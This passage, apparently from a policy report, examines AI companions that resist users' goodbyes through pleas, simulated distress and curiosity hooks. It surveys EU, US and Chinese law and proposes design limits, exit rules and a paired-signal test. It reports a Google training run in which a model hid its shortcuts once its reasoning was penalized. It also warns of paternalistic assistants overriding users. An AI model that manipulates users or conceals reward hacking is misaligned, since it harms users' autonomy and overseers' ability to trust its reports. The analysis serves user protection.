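2. The technique materially distorts a person's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The company need not have aimed at this, because the effect is enough.
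3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The regulator still has to show distorted behavior and significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique.

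Suppose an AI companion answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" The plea isn't subliminal, because the user can see it, but a regulator could call it deceptive, since nothing happens to the software when the user closes the app. It would be a weak defense for the company to say that the model picked up the plea in training and nobody wrote it on purpose, because the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices say the ban can cover manipulative techniques that a system has learned without its provider intending it.

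The evidence of distorted behavior is mixed. In the farewell experiments, this plea kept people about 26 seconds longer than a plain goodbye did. But most of those who wrote back only repeated that they were going, which doesn't suggest they had lost the ability to decide.

Significant harm is much harder to show. If the plea kept someone talking for those 26 extra seconds every night for a year, the total would be about 2.6 hours, compared with about 8.3 hours for the curiosity hook, which added 82 seconds. Under the AI Act's introduction, harm can build up over time, but a regulator would need evidence of lost sleep, damaged relationships or something comparably serious, and there is almost no research on the long-term effects of these replies. A companion that threatens suicide during a breakup, as one of Chen and Hiniker's participants described, would make a stronger case.

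Article 5(1)(b) helps protect a 14-year-old user because age is one of the vulnerabilities it lists. It does much less for a lonely adult, because the Commission's guidelines treat loneliness as something anyone can experience, not as a specific social or economic situation, and leave its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a). Lonely people therefore get no extra protection for their loneliness, although they are the most likely to want a companion.

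### Platforms and consumer law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't require proof of harm. But the DSA defines an online platform as a service that distributes its users' content to the public. A private chat with an AI companion doesn't do this, so many companion apps probably fall outside Article 25. An app that lets people publish characters for others to use is more likely to be covered.

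The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to users' well-being. The Commission has begun to apply these duties to addictive design. In February 2026, it issued preliminary findings that TikTok had broken the DSA, partly because its infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them. In July, the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram and wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*). Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides.

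These cases show that the Commission is willing to treat a design as a legal problem even when the videos themselves are harmless. An AI companion that pleads with users to stay after they say goodbye is harder to defend than a video app that keeps scrolling, because its users have said they want to stop, which the video app can only infer.

For adults, the EU's most useful law at present may be the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice and leads to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this term has come to include a decision to continue using a service, not only a purchase. A regulator could therefore argue that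 an AI companion's plea for the user to stay is an aggressive practice even if the user pays nothing, and would not have to prove significant harm.

A regulator would still have to show that the pressure was strong enough to significantly impair an average consumer's choice. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design, but that such design has kept spreading under rules that make regulators prove unfairness through complex assessments. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a group that has long campaigned for stricter rules.

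### An off switch for addictive features

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission published the proposal on November 11, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions, so it is not yet binding. The law firm Goodwin (2025) estimated that a final law could enter into force by late 2027. The regulation would apply 12 months later, so companies may have until late 2028 to comply.

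Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Its wording resembles that of Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) identifies this broader scope as the main difference. A companion app would be covered even if it isn't a platform.

The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. One is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. The drafters probably had pop-ups in mind, but the description also fits an AI companion that responds to a user's goodbye with a plea to stay and repeats the plea after a second goodbye. The ban might not cover a single plea, because it isn't repeated, or the curiosity hook, because the company could argue that the companion was only adding something to the conversation.

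Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, describes these AI interactions as ones that simulate a personal relationship to encourage people to keep interacting. It also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, which seem to include a companion's message that it misses someone. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and a related one for children are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

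Article 17 mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the requirement also covers features that their makers could reasonably have foreseen would encourage compulsive use. A company therefore couldn't avoid it by saying that clingy behavior emerged from training by accident.

How much the switch would help depends on what it turns off. If it stops a companion from resisting goodbyes and sending unprompted messages, users can keep the relationship without the pressure. If it turns off the simulated relationship altogether, most people who want a companion will leave the relationship on and still face the pressure. The switch also doesn't help users who never find it, or who don't realize that a well-timed cliffhanger is part of the product's design.

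The Commission considered having attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience, although 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. She compares the likely result to cookie banners, where companies made the legal right to refuse hard to use. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had recommended off-by-default settings and a presumption that addictive design is unfair when it removes cues to disengage or uses emotional profiling. EDRi's approach is better for companions because someone who has just said goodbye should not also have to find a settings menu.

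The proposal might also help lonely adults by letting regulators judge a practice from the viewpoint of a vulnerable consumer and by recognizing that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. Sibony and colleagues welcome this. But the circumstances must be grave enough to impair the person's judgment, and Domínguez de Olazábal objects that exhaustion, distress or loneliness can make someone easier to pressure without meeting that test.

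According to the Commission's impact assessment, the whole proposal could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Companies would spend about €678 million a year on compliance. These figures also cover subscriptions, pricing and games, so they can't show whether the rules on addictive features are worthwhile on their own.

### Emotional dependency in the KIDS Act

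On September 17, 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the KIDS Act. Article 14 would require companies to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. It would also prevent chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it.

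Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and invites them to come back. Each message looks harmless, but hundreds of them may lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. Article 14 is meant to address this cumulative effect, which a rule applied only to single messages would not cover.

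The drawback is that a developer has to predict when attachment will become dependency, which may take months to appear and may develop differently in a 10-year-old than in a 17-year-old. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, even though training can produce the behavior the article targets. A developer could remove every instruction to be clingy and still reward the model for long conversations. The risk assessment required before release should reveal the result, but only if the developer tests for it.

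### What the American companion laws require

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include limits on manipulative engagement.

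California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, sets modest limits on how companion chatbots prolong engagement. If a company knows that a user is under 18, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a clause that required reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and to stop companions from encouraging more use. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A newer California law, SB 1119, adds a general duty to take reasonable measures against harmful chatbot behavior and requires risk assessments and independent audits.

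Washington's HB 2225 comes closest to a rule about exit signals. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors. The law's examples include prompting the user to return for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end the conversation, reduce their use or delete their account. "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly fits the last example. The curiosity hook expresses no distress, so the law would cover it only under its broader ban on prolonging an emotional relationship. The attorney general can enforce the law, and injured users can sue under the state's consumer protection act.

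Oregon's SB 1546 similarly restricts simulated distress when a minor wants to leave, as well as rewards on an unpredictable schedule. It also requires break reminders every three hours and lets injured users sue. Colorado's HB 26-1263 bars companies from giving minors points or similar rewards with the intent to increase engagement, so a company could defend itself by arguing that its rewards had another purpose, such as teaching vocabulary. Colorado does more than most states to identify minors, because companies must estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable methods instead of waiting until they have reason to know that a user is a minor.

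Connecticut's law is stricter than any of these. It bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. That standard is very hard to meet, because a language model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes it hard enough.

### Can a timer do much good?

Legislators favor break reminders because companies can add them easily and inspectors can check them by timing a session. The reminders also don't require a camera or a guess about what the user is thinking. But a teenager who talks to an AI companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night will never see a three-hour reminder. If the reminder does appear, the companion's next message may give the user a reason to ignore it, unless another rule forbids such messages.

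A reminder sent when the user seems tired could be more useful than one on a fixed timer, and office workers in the 2020 study of transitions and breaks liked adaptive break reminders of this kind. But the app would have to monitor users for tiredness, and it could use the same information to identify when they are least able to resist attempts to keep them engaged. A fixed timer is safer to require by law, though three hours is a long time to wait.

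### New York's twelve features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It prohibits companies from offering twelve categories of chatbot feature to users under 18. Some categories concern sexual content or self-harm, and others cover output that suggests human emotions, implies a personal relationship, flatters the user or asks unprompted emotional questions. The law also restricts designs that optimize engagement at the expense of safety rules.

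According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the bill sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to keep them longer. New York doesn't need a separate rule for goodbyes, because the law already bars companion chatbots from claiming to have feelings. A chatbot that said it was hurt when a user left would clearly break the law, but one that said "I want to say one more thing" might not.

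New York's law covers far more than companion apps. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a covered chatbot, which includes any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else, so a general assistant that helps with homework would usually be covered.

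It also applies to anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, so adults get the same protection as children until they prove their age. Companies will have a reason to encourage verification, which carries its own privacy risk. They must offer several methods, including one that doesn't rely on government identification, and delete the age data afterwards, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

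Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. A company could also have to shut down the chatbot and destroy data, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission

No US federal law deals specifically with AI companions that discourage people from leaving. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether they affect adults or children. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A company would argue that users can avoid a longer chat by closing the window. Deception may be easier to prove, for example if an app promises that its companion never pressures users but the companion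 does.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not allege that any company had broken the law. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) also mentions a 67-page complaint to the FTC about AI companions. A complaint can prompt an investigation but doesn't oblige the FTC to begin one.

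States can also use their own consumer laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. If the states succeed, general consumer law may protect American adults better than the new companion laws do.

### China's duty to let users leave

China's internet regulator proposed a more direct rule in December 2025, in draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft required companies that offer emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit and not to obstruct users who wanted to leave. When a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or saying so, the service had to stop promptly. After two hours of continuous use, it had to show a reminder to take a break.

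The duty to stop when a user ends the conversation applied to adults, and a regulator could enforce it without deciding whether a reply was manipulative or had caused harm. It would apply equally to curiosity hooks and pleas to stay, since both prolong the conversation. None of the American or European rules described here covers both so simply.

The draft also made a more intrusive demand, expecting companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. To protect users this way, a company would have to collect more information about their state of mind, in a country where they have little protection against the government obtaining it. Other countries could adopt the duty to accept a user's goodbye without any of this monitoring.

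### Objections to the new rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank for science and technology policy, criticizes the European proposals and calls addictive design a "made-up category". It points out that social media addiction isn't a recognized disorder, and says the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It also argues that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "excessive" use, engaging books and television might qualify too.

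ITIF is right that engagement differs from addiction, and evidence about video feeds is of little use for judging AI companions. But a practice can be unfair enough to ban without causing a disorder, as with hidden subscription fees. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) base their case for regulation on users' autonomy as well as their well-being, and argue that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative designs. ITIF's objection is strongest against rules that use words such as "excessive", and very weak against a rule that software must let users end a conversation when they say goodbye.

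A second objection concerns free speech. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's vague language raises First Amendment problems and could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. The concern is reasonable for some of the twelve categories. For example, New York restricts output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, and courts are usually suspicious of laws that single out opinions.

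American courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. That September, a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive social media feeds for minors stand but blocked a provision about displaying "like" counts. A duty to end the session when asked should be easier to defend than a law that forbids sad goodbyes but allows cheerful ones, because the duty depends much less on what the chatbot says.

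Vague wording also makes compliance difficult. In an example Brinsa cites from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child confides in a chatbot and it answers "I'm proud of you for telling me that", but the company can't be sure whether the reply legally counts as ordinary support or illegal flattery. New York also restricts the use of personal information that a child shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. If a child mentioned a peanut allergy one day and asked about a candy bar the next, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier information to warn them. Because the law refers to behavior "at any point" in a conversation, a single odd reply might count as a violation.

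Regulators can fix some of these problems. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026, and New York's attorney general can add features to the state's list by regulation. But the allergy problem comes from the text of the law, so legislators should correct it. It is safer for such laws to name specific behaviors, as Washington's does with simulated distress when a user says goodbye. A narrow rule will miss some new tactics, but developers can follow it and testers can check whether they do.

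### Who gets protection

If a 35-year-old says good night to an AI companion and it replies with a plea to stay, they could complain in the EU that the plea is an aggressive commercial practice, though their case would be untested and perhaps not worth a lawyer's fee. Washington's rule about simulated distress wouldn't apply because they aren't a minor. New York's protection, which starts in January 2027, would cover them only if the company hadn't verified their age. California's law entitles them to be told that they are talking to software if they might otherwise think it was human, but they probably know that already.

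| Law | Who is protected | Behavior covered | Must intent or harm be shown? | Who can take action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Everyone | Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Likely significant harm; a distorting effect is enough | Regulators |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploiting the vulnerability | Likely significant harm; a distorting effect is enough | Regulators |
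| DSA, Article 25 | Users of online platforms | Manipulative interfaces | Neither | Regulators |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers | Aggressive or misleading practices | Neither, but a likely effect on decisions | National authorities and consumers |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Consumers | Manipulative interfaces; addictive features without an off switch | Neither for an interface likely to manipulate | National authorities; the Commission in some cross-border cases |
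| KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors | Simulated relationships likely to create dependency | Likely dependency | Regulators |
| California SB 243 | Known minors, for breaks | Failure to give break reminders | Injury, to sue | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225 (2027) | Minors | Prompts to return, discouraging breaks, distress at goodbyes | Injury, for private suits | Attorney general and injured users |
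| Oregon SB 1546 (2027) | Minors | Unpredictable rewards, distress at goodbyes | Injury, to sue | Injured users |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 (2027) | Minors | Rewards for engagement | Intent to increase engagement | Attorney general |
| New York S9051B (2027) | Minors and users of unchecked age | Twelve categories of feature | Neither for most features | Attorney general |
| FTC Act | Everyone in the US | Unfair or deceptive practices | Substantial injury, for unfairness | FTC |
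| China's draft of December 2025 | All users | Obstructing exit; no reminder after two hours | Neither | Regulators |

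## What limits could be built into the model or the system around it?

A developer can limit how a model responds to signals of user attention in four places: the data the model receives, the parts of a reply that a signal may change, the reward used in training, and the written principles the model learns to follow. Each limit leaves gaps that another can partly fill. Controls outside the model can also give users some protection.

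### Withholding the signal

The simplest limit is to withhold the attention signal from the model. Zhang's chatbot, for example, could leave out of the language model's input the line about the user being distracted. Other software could still use the camera to dim the screen or pause a video.

One limit is to withhold attention signals from the model. A model that never receives pupil measurements, for example, can't time a curiosity hook to a change in pupil size. An inspector can check this limit fairly easily by reading what the software sends to the model. Withholding the signals also keeps an agent from becoming less careful when its user looks away, but it prevents the agent from holding a question until the user finishes a phone call.

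The main drawback of withholding attention signals from a model is losing the help they make possible, such as a tutor noticing that a student has drifted. Withholding them also fails when the same information reaches the model another way. Suppose a bored user takes forty seconds to type "ok". With the eye tracker off, the model still receives the short reply, and if the app time-stamps each message, it receives the delay too. The developer could remove the time stamps, but then the model couldn't warn someone that their train leaves in ten minutes. Nor does withholding signals fix a model that has already learned, from training on engagement, to prolong conversations with everyone.

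### Letting the signal change only listed things

A less drastic limit lets the system use the signal, but only to change things on a short list, such as when a reply arrives and how long it is. Let x be the conversation so far, s the attention signal and C the content of the next reply. The limit requires that

P(C | x, s) = P(C | x)

for every value of s. In words, the content must be independent of the signal once the conversation is fixed. Timing and length may still depend on s.

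Length is hard to separate from content, because a shorter reply usually contains less. One solution is for the model to write three versions of its reply, from brief to full, using only the conversation. A separate program then reads the signal and chooses a version and one of, say, four delays. C now stands for the set of three versions, which the signal can't affect. The signal can only select among 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, and a reviewer can read all three texts in advance and would find, for example, a brief version that ended on a cliffhanger.

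This limit would rule out Zhang's template for distracted users, which adds "Did you know?" facts when attention falls. It would also rule out some of the best-supported help. For example, the biology tutor Guru repeated its last point or asked a question about it when a student's mind seemed to wander, so its content depended on the signal.

The developer of an AI tutor could add those two responses to the list, but the entries would have to be narrow. "Ask a question about the last point" is easy to check, whereas "ask a question" would also allow an AI companion to ask a bored user what they are wearing.

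### Why goodbyes need their own rule

The independence condition does not restrict a companion's replies when the user's own words carry the signal. A goodbye is part of the conversation, so anyone who knows x already knows s. Testing the condition means comparing replies to the same conversation under different signals, but here only one signal is possible. A companion would therefore satisfy the condition even if it answered every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!"

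Deleting goodbyes from the model's input wouldn't help, because an AI companion would then carry on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. Ignoring a goodbye is one of the six tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

The developer therefore needs a separate rule about how to answer an exit signal. A workable version might be:

- The reply may say goodbye, answer anything the user asked in the same message, and report unfinished work or an urgent fact, such as a booking that is about to expire.
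- It may not ask a question, raise a new topic or describe how the user's departure makes the companion feel.
- The app then sends nothing until the user returns, except reminders that the user has set.
- A safety check is allowed if the user seems to be in danger.

The ban on new topics matters most because it stops the system from using curiosity to keep users talking, which a ban on guilt-tripping would miss. The permission to report urgent facts is the most likely loophole, since a company could have its system call something urgent every night. Listing the permitted kinds of fact would help close it.

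Software also has to recognize when a user is saying goodbye, and it could be misled by a sentence like "I have to go to the dentist tomorrow," which contains the words "I have to go." If it mistakes that sentence for a goodbye, the reply will be oddly abrupt, but the user can keep typing. Missing a real goodbye is worse, because the user then sees whatever the model would otherwise have said. The developer should therefore accept more false detections in order to miss fewer real goodbyes. But no such rule can cover every short or slow reply, because most of them don't mean that the person wants to leave. How the model responds to those depends heavily on its training.

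### Keeping attention out of the reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a method for working out what a reward gives an AI system a reason to influence. They draw a diagram of the system's decision, the things it affects and the reward, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a chatbot that a company trains on time spent, a small version of the diagram has two routes:

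- reply → user's attachment → time spent → reward
- reply → user's problem solved → time spent → reward

A system has what the paper calls an instrumental control incentive if it can gain reward by influencing something that in turn affects the reward. Such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has arrows leading from the decision to that thing and from there to the reward. Attachment and problem-solving both meet this condition, so training may favor replies that make people attached. The diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. If attachment didn't lengthen conversations, the chatbot would gain nothing by increasing it.

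If the developer stops rewarding the model for time spent, the model no longer earns that reward by solving users' problems or through their attachment to it. The developer can then restore the reward for solving problems by having experts judge whether the reply did so. Asking users to rate the reply is riskier, because people who are attached to a chatbot may give it higher ratings, which would again reward the model for attachment. The developer therefore has to check everything that feeds into the reward.

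Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest a way to keep part of a reward like this while removing the incentive to change the user. The developer marks some things as delicate, meaning that the system shouldn't use them as a means to an end. Training then counts only the effects of a reply that don't pass through them. If attachment is the delicate part, the reward for a reply a is

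T(a, m₀) − T(a₀, m₀)

where T is the time the user spends, a₀ is a neutral reply and m₀ is how attached the user would be after that neutral reply. The formula asks how much longer the person would have stayed if the reply had left their attachment alone.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that the effects on time simply add up:

| Reply | Minutes added by solving the problem | Minutes added by attachment | Reward for time spent | Reward that ignores attachment |
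|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear explanation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A declaration of love | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

A chatbot rewarded for time would learn to add the declaration of love to its explanations. Under the other reward, the declaration earns nothing.

Nobody can observe this imaginary user whose attachment stayed the same, so the developer has to estimate their behavior with a model of users, and training may exploit any mistake in that model. The developer also has to specify which parts of the user's mind are delicate. Listing attachment but forgetting curiosity would leave the curiosity hook fully rewarded, while protecting every part of the user's mind would leave a tutor with no reward for teaching. Even a perfect version would remove only the incentive to make people attached. A warm, helpful chatbot could still do so by accident, and the reward would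 not discourage it.

Leaving time spent out of a chatbot's reward altogether is simpler and safer. This does discard information that is sometimes useful, since the trial of the support chatbot Ash found more return visits alongside signs of benefit. A company can still track return visits to learn whether its product is failing.

Developers who keep attention data out of training must also keep it out of the decision about which version to release. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a chatbot without any engagement data, then releases the one with the longest conversations. If some versions happen to be clingier than others, this choice favors them, much as a reward for engagement would during training.

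### Training on written principles

Lists and rewards cover the situations a developer has thought of. A model that has learned a general principle against prolonging use for its own sake might also behave well in situations the developer didn't anticipate, such as when a user's replies slowly get shorter.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should not optimize for engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Businesses that build products on Claude can change much of its behavior,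 but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their interests, such as by exploiting their emotions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's intention to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment is more specific than most companies' promises, but it lets OpenAI decide which time benefits the user.

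Another gap in the rule behind this commitment is that it may not cover companies that build companion apps on OpenAI's models. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) barred its models from pursuing revenue for "OpenAI or other large language model providers", and a companion company isn't clearly either. The models also generally follow the instructions of the businesses that use them. An instruction to keep lonely users talking might still break the Spec's red line against using the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version left the red lines unchanged.

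That version makes human agency one of OpenAI's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz also quotes passages critical of a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". On this view, a prediction that the user would enjoy another hour doesn't justify a companion's use of a hook to keep them talking.

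The same principle also limits well-meaning models, which matters because the main risk of relying on a model's judgment is paternalism. An assistant that has learned to discourage dependence might cut short a conversation that a housebound person enjoys, or keep telling them to see their friends. Under the 2026 Spec, the assistant may mention something the user might have overlooked, such as how late it is, but the user decides what to do.

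### From the document to the behavior

Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) found that models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 complied with OpenAI's Model Spec on 72% to 89% of test prompts. OpenAI says such gaps can arise because training lags behind the Spec or accidentally teaches the opposite, and because it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

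The Spec also describes only the model. An app could run a model that says goodbye politely and then have a separate program send the user a sad notification an hour later.

A mistake at Google suggests another way training can go wrong. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that during one training run it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

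Penalizing visible hooks could have a similar result. Graders would easily spot "Please don't leave", and the model would learn not to write it. But they might miss an answer that leaves out a useful step, which the user then has to ask for. If users write back more often after such answers, and something in training still rewards that, the model could learn to leave steps out instead.

The comparison is inexact because Google penalized the model's reasoning, whereas a penalty on hooks would apply to the replies, which users can at least see. Training is also unlikely to produce subtler hooks if nothing rewards the model for keeping people talking. Training against hooks is therefore much safer once the developer has removed engagement from the reward. If the developer still rewards engagement, this training might produce a chatbot that passes inspection but is just as hard to stop using.

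### Settings and local processing

Users need some controls that don't depend on the model following instructions. A model might ignore an instruction such as "the user doesn't want reminders," but it can't send a reminder through an app that blocks them. A setting that ends the session after a goodbye would also work regardless of what the model does.

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec recommends recording an agent's permissions in a structured form that the platform can enforce and audit. Each record must include a time after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new record. Permission to use attention signals could work the same way. For example, a record might let an AI tutor use the webcam only to pause a lesson and require the tutor to ask again after a month, which would protect people who agreed once and forgot.

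Other tools give people information about their own habits. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude. Anthropic lists it beside its own paper, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which analyzes 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often AI undermines people's own judgment. A review of the past month doesn't interrupt anyone and might show someone that they talk to a chatbot mostly after midnight, though the people who most need such a review may be the least likely to open it.

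Another limit is to process attention signals on the user's own device. A phone can analyze the camera image, detect that nobody is looking and delete the image without sending anything to the company. The company then has no recordings to store, leak or use for training. But the software has to be small enough to run on a phone, which may make it less accurate.

Local processing doesn't stop manipulation, however, because a program on the phone could still choose a hook when its owner looks bored. The company can also find out that the user is bored without receiving the image, if the phone asks its server for a shorter reply every time it detects boredom. The three prepared versions described earlier would avoid this, provided that the server always sends all three and the company can't tell which one the phone displayed.

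### A watchdog beside the chat

An independent program can also watch the chatbot for the user. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested one that appears as a cartoon dog next to a chat window. A separate language model checks each exchange for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favoring a brand and claiming human feelings or memories. When it finds one, the dog barks and shows a question that invites the user to think again. The dog doesn't block or rewrite the chatbot's reply.

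The researchers scripted a chatbot to manipulate users in ten of its 28 replies, then had 150 people use it to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. They randomly divided the participants into five groups of 30. Two groups got a briefing about manipulation beforehand, and two got warnings during the chat. One group in each pair also had to write something.

| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative replies |
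|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The warning that people could dismiss was the only form of help that clearly beat no help. In one choice, the chatbot praised a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than its rival. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings. Making people write an answer didn't improve on this, though Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted it would.

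The warnings changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across all the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, even though they always had a button for doing so. This is further evidence against protections that rely on users to recognize and report manipulation.

The dog also barked at the wrong time fairly often. On average, people in the most successful group got about nine warnings on manipulative replies and four on replies that the researchers had scripted as neutral, so nearly a third of the warnings were probably false. No group got warnings at random moments, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from catching manipulation and how much from general wariness. The main measure counted only decisions that followed a manipulative reply, so we also don't know whether the barking put people off good advice.

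It is unclear whether this warning would help someone leave a companion. The experiment tested choices about hotels and presentations rather than goodbyes, and its participants had no relationship with the chatbot. A person who has confided in a companion for a year may resent a program that calls the companion's affection manipulative. Still, the warning would come at a useful time, just after the companion's plea and before the user replies.

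Privacy is another obstacle, because a watchdog has to read everything. The researchers ran theirs on their own server, although they chose a model that anyone can download so that later versions might run on the user's device. That model has 70 billion parameters, too many to run on an ordinary phone. They also designed the watchdog to work like a browser extension, which couldn't read a conversation in a companion's phone app unless the company or the phone's maker gave it access.

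## How can anyone test whether a system exploits attention?

A tester can run the same conversation twice, change only the attention signal, and compare what the system does. This paired-signal test shows whether an app reacts to signs that its user is drifting away or leaving. A tester can use it, for example, to check a developer's promise that attention signals change only the timing and length of replies. For a text chatbot, the tester needs only ordinary access to the product.

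### Running the test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a companion tries harder to hold people who are losing interest. The test has five steps:

1. Write 50 ordinary conversations, each ending with a message from the user.
2. Make three copies of each, in which the user is attentive, idle or leaving. Everything else stays the same, including the account's history.
3. Run each copy 20 times, because a language model can answer the same message in many ways.
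4. Shuffle the replies and give them to judges who don't know which copy each one came from. The judges mark re-engagement moves from a written list, such as pleading or hinting at a secret.
5. Compare how often the moves appear under each signal.

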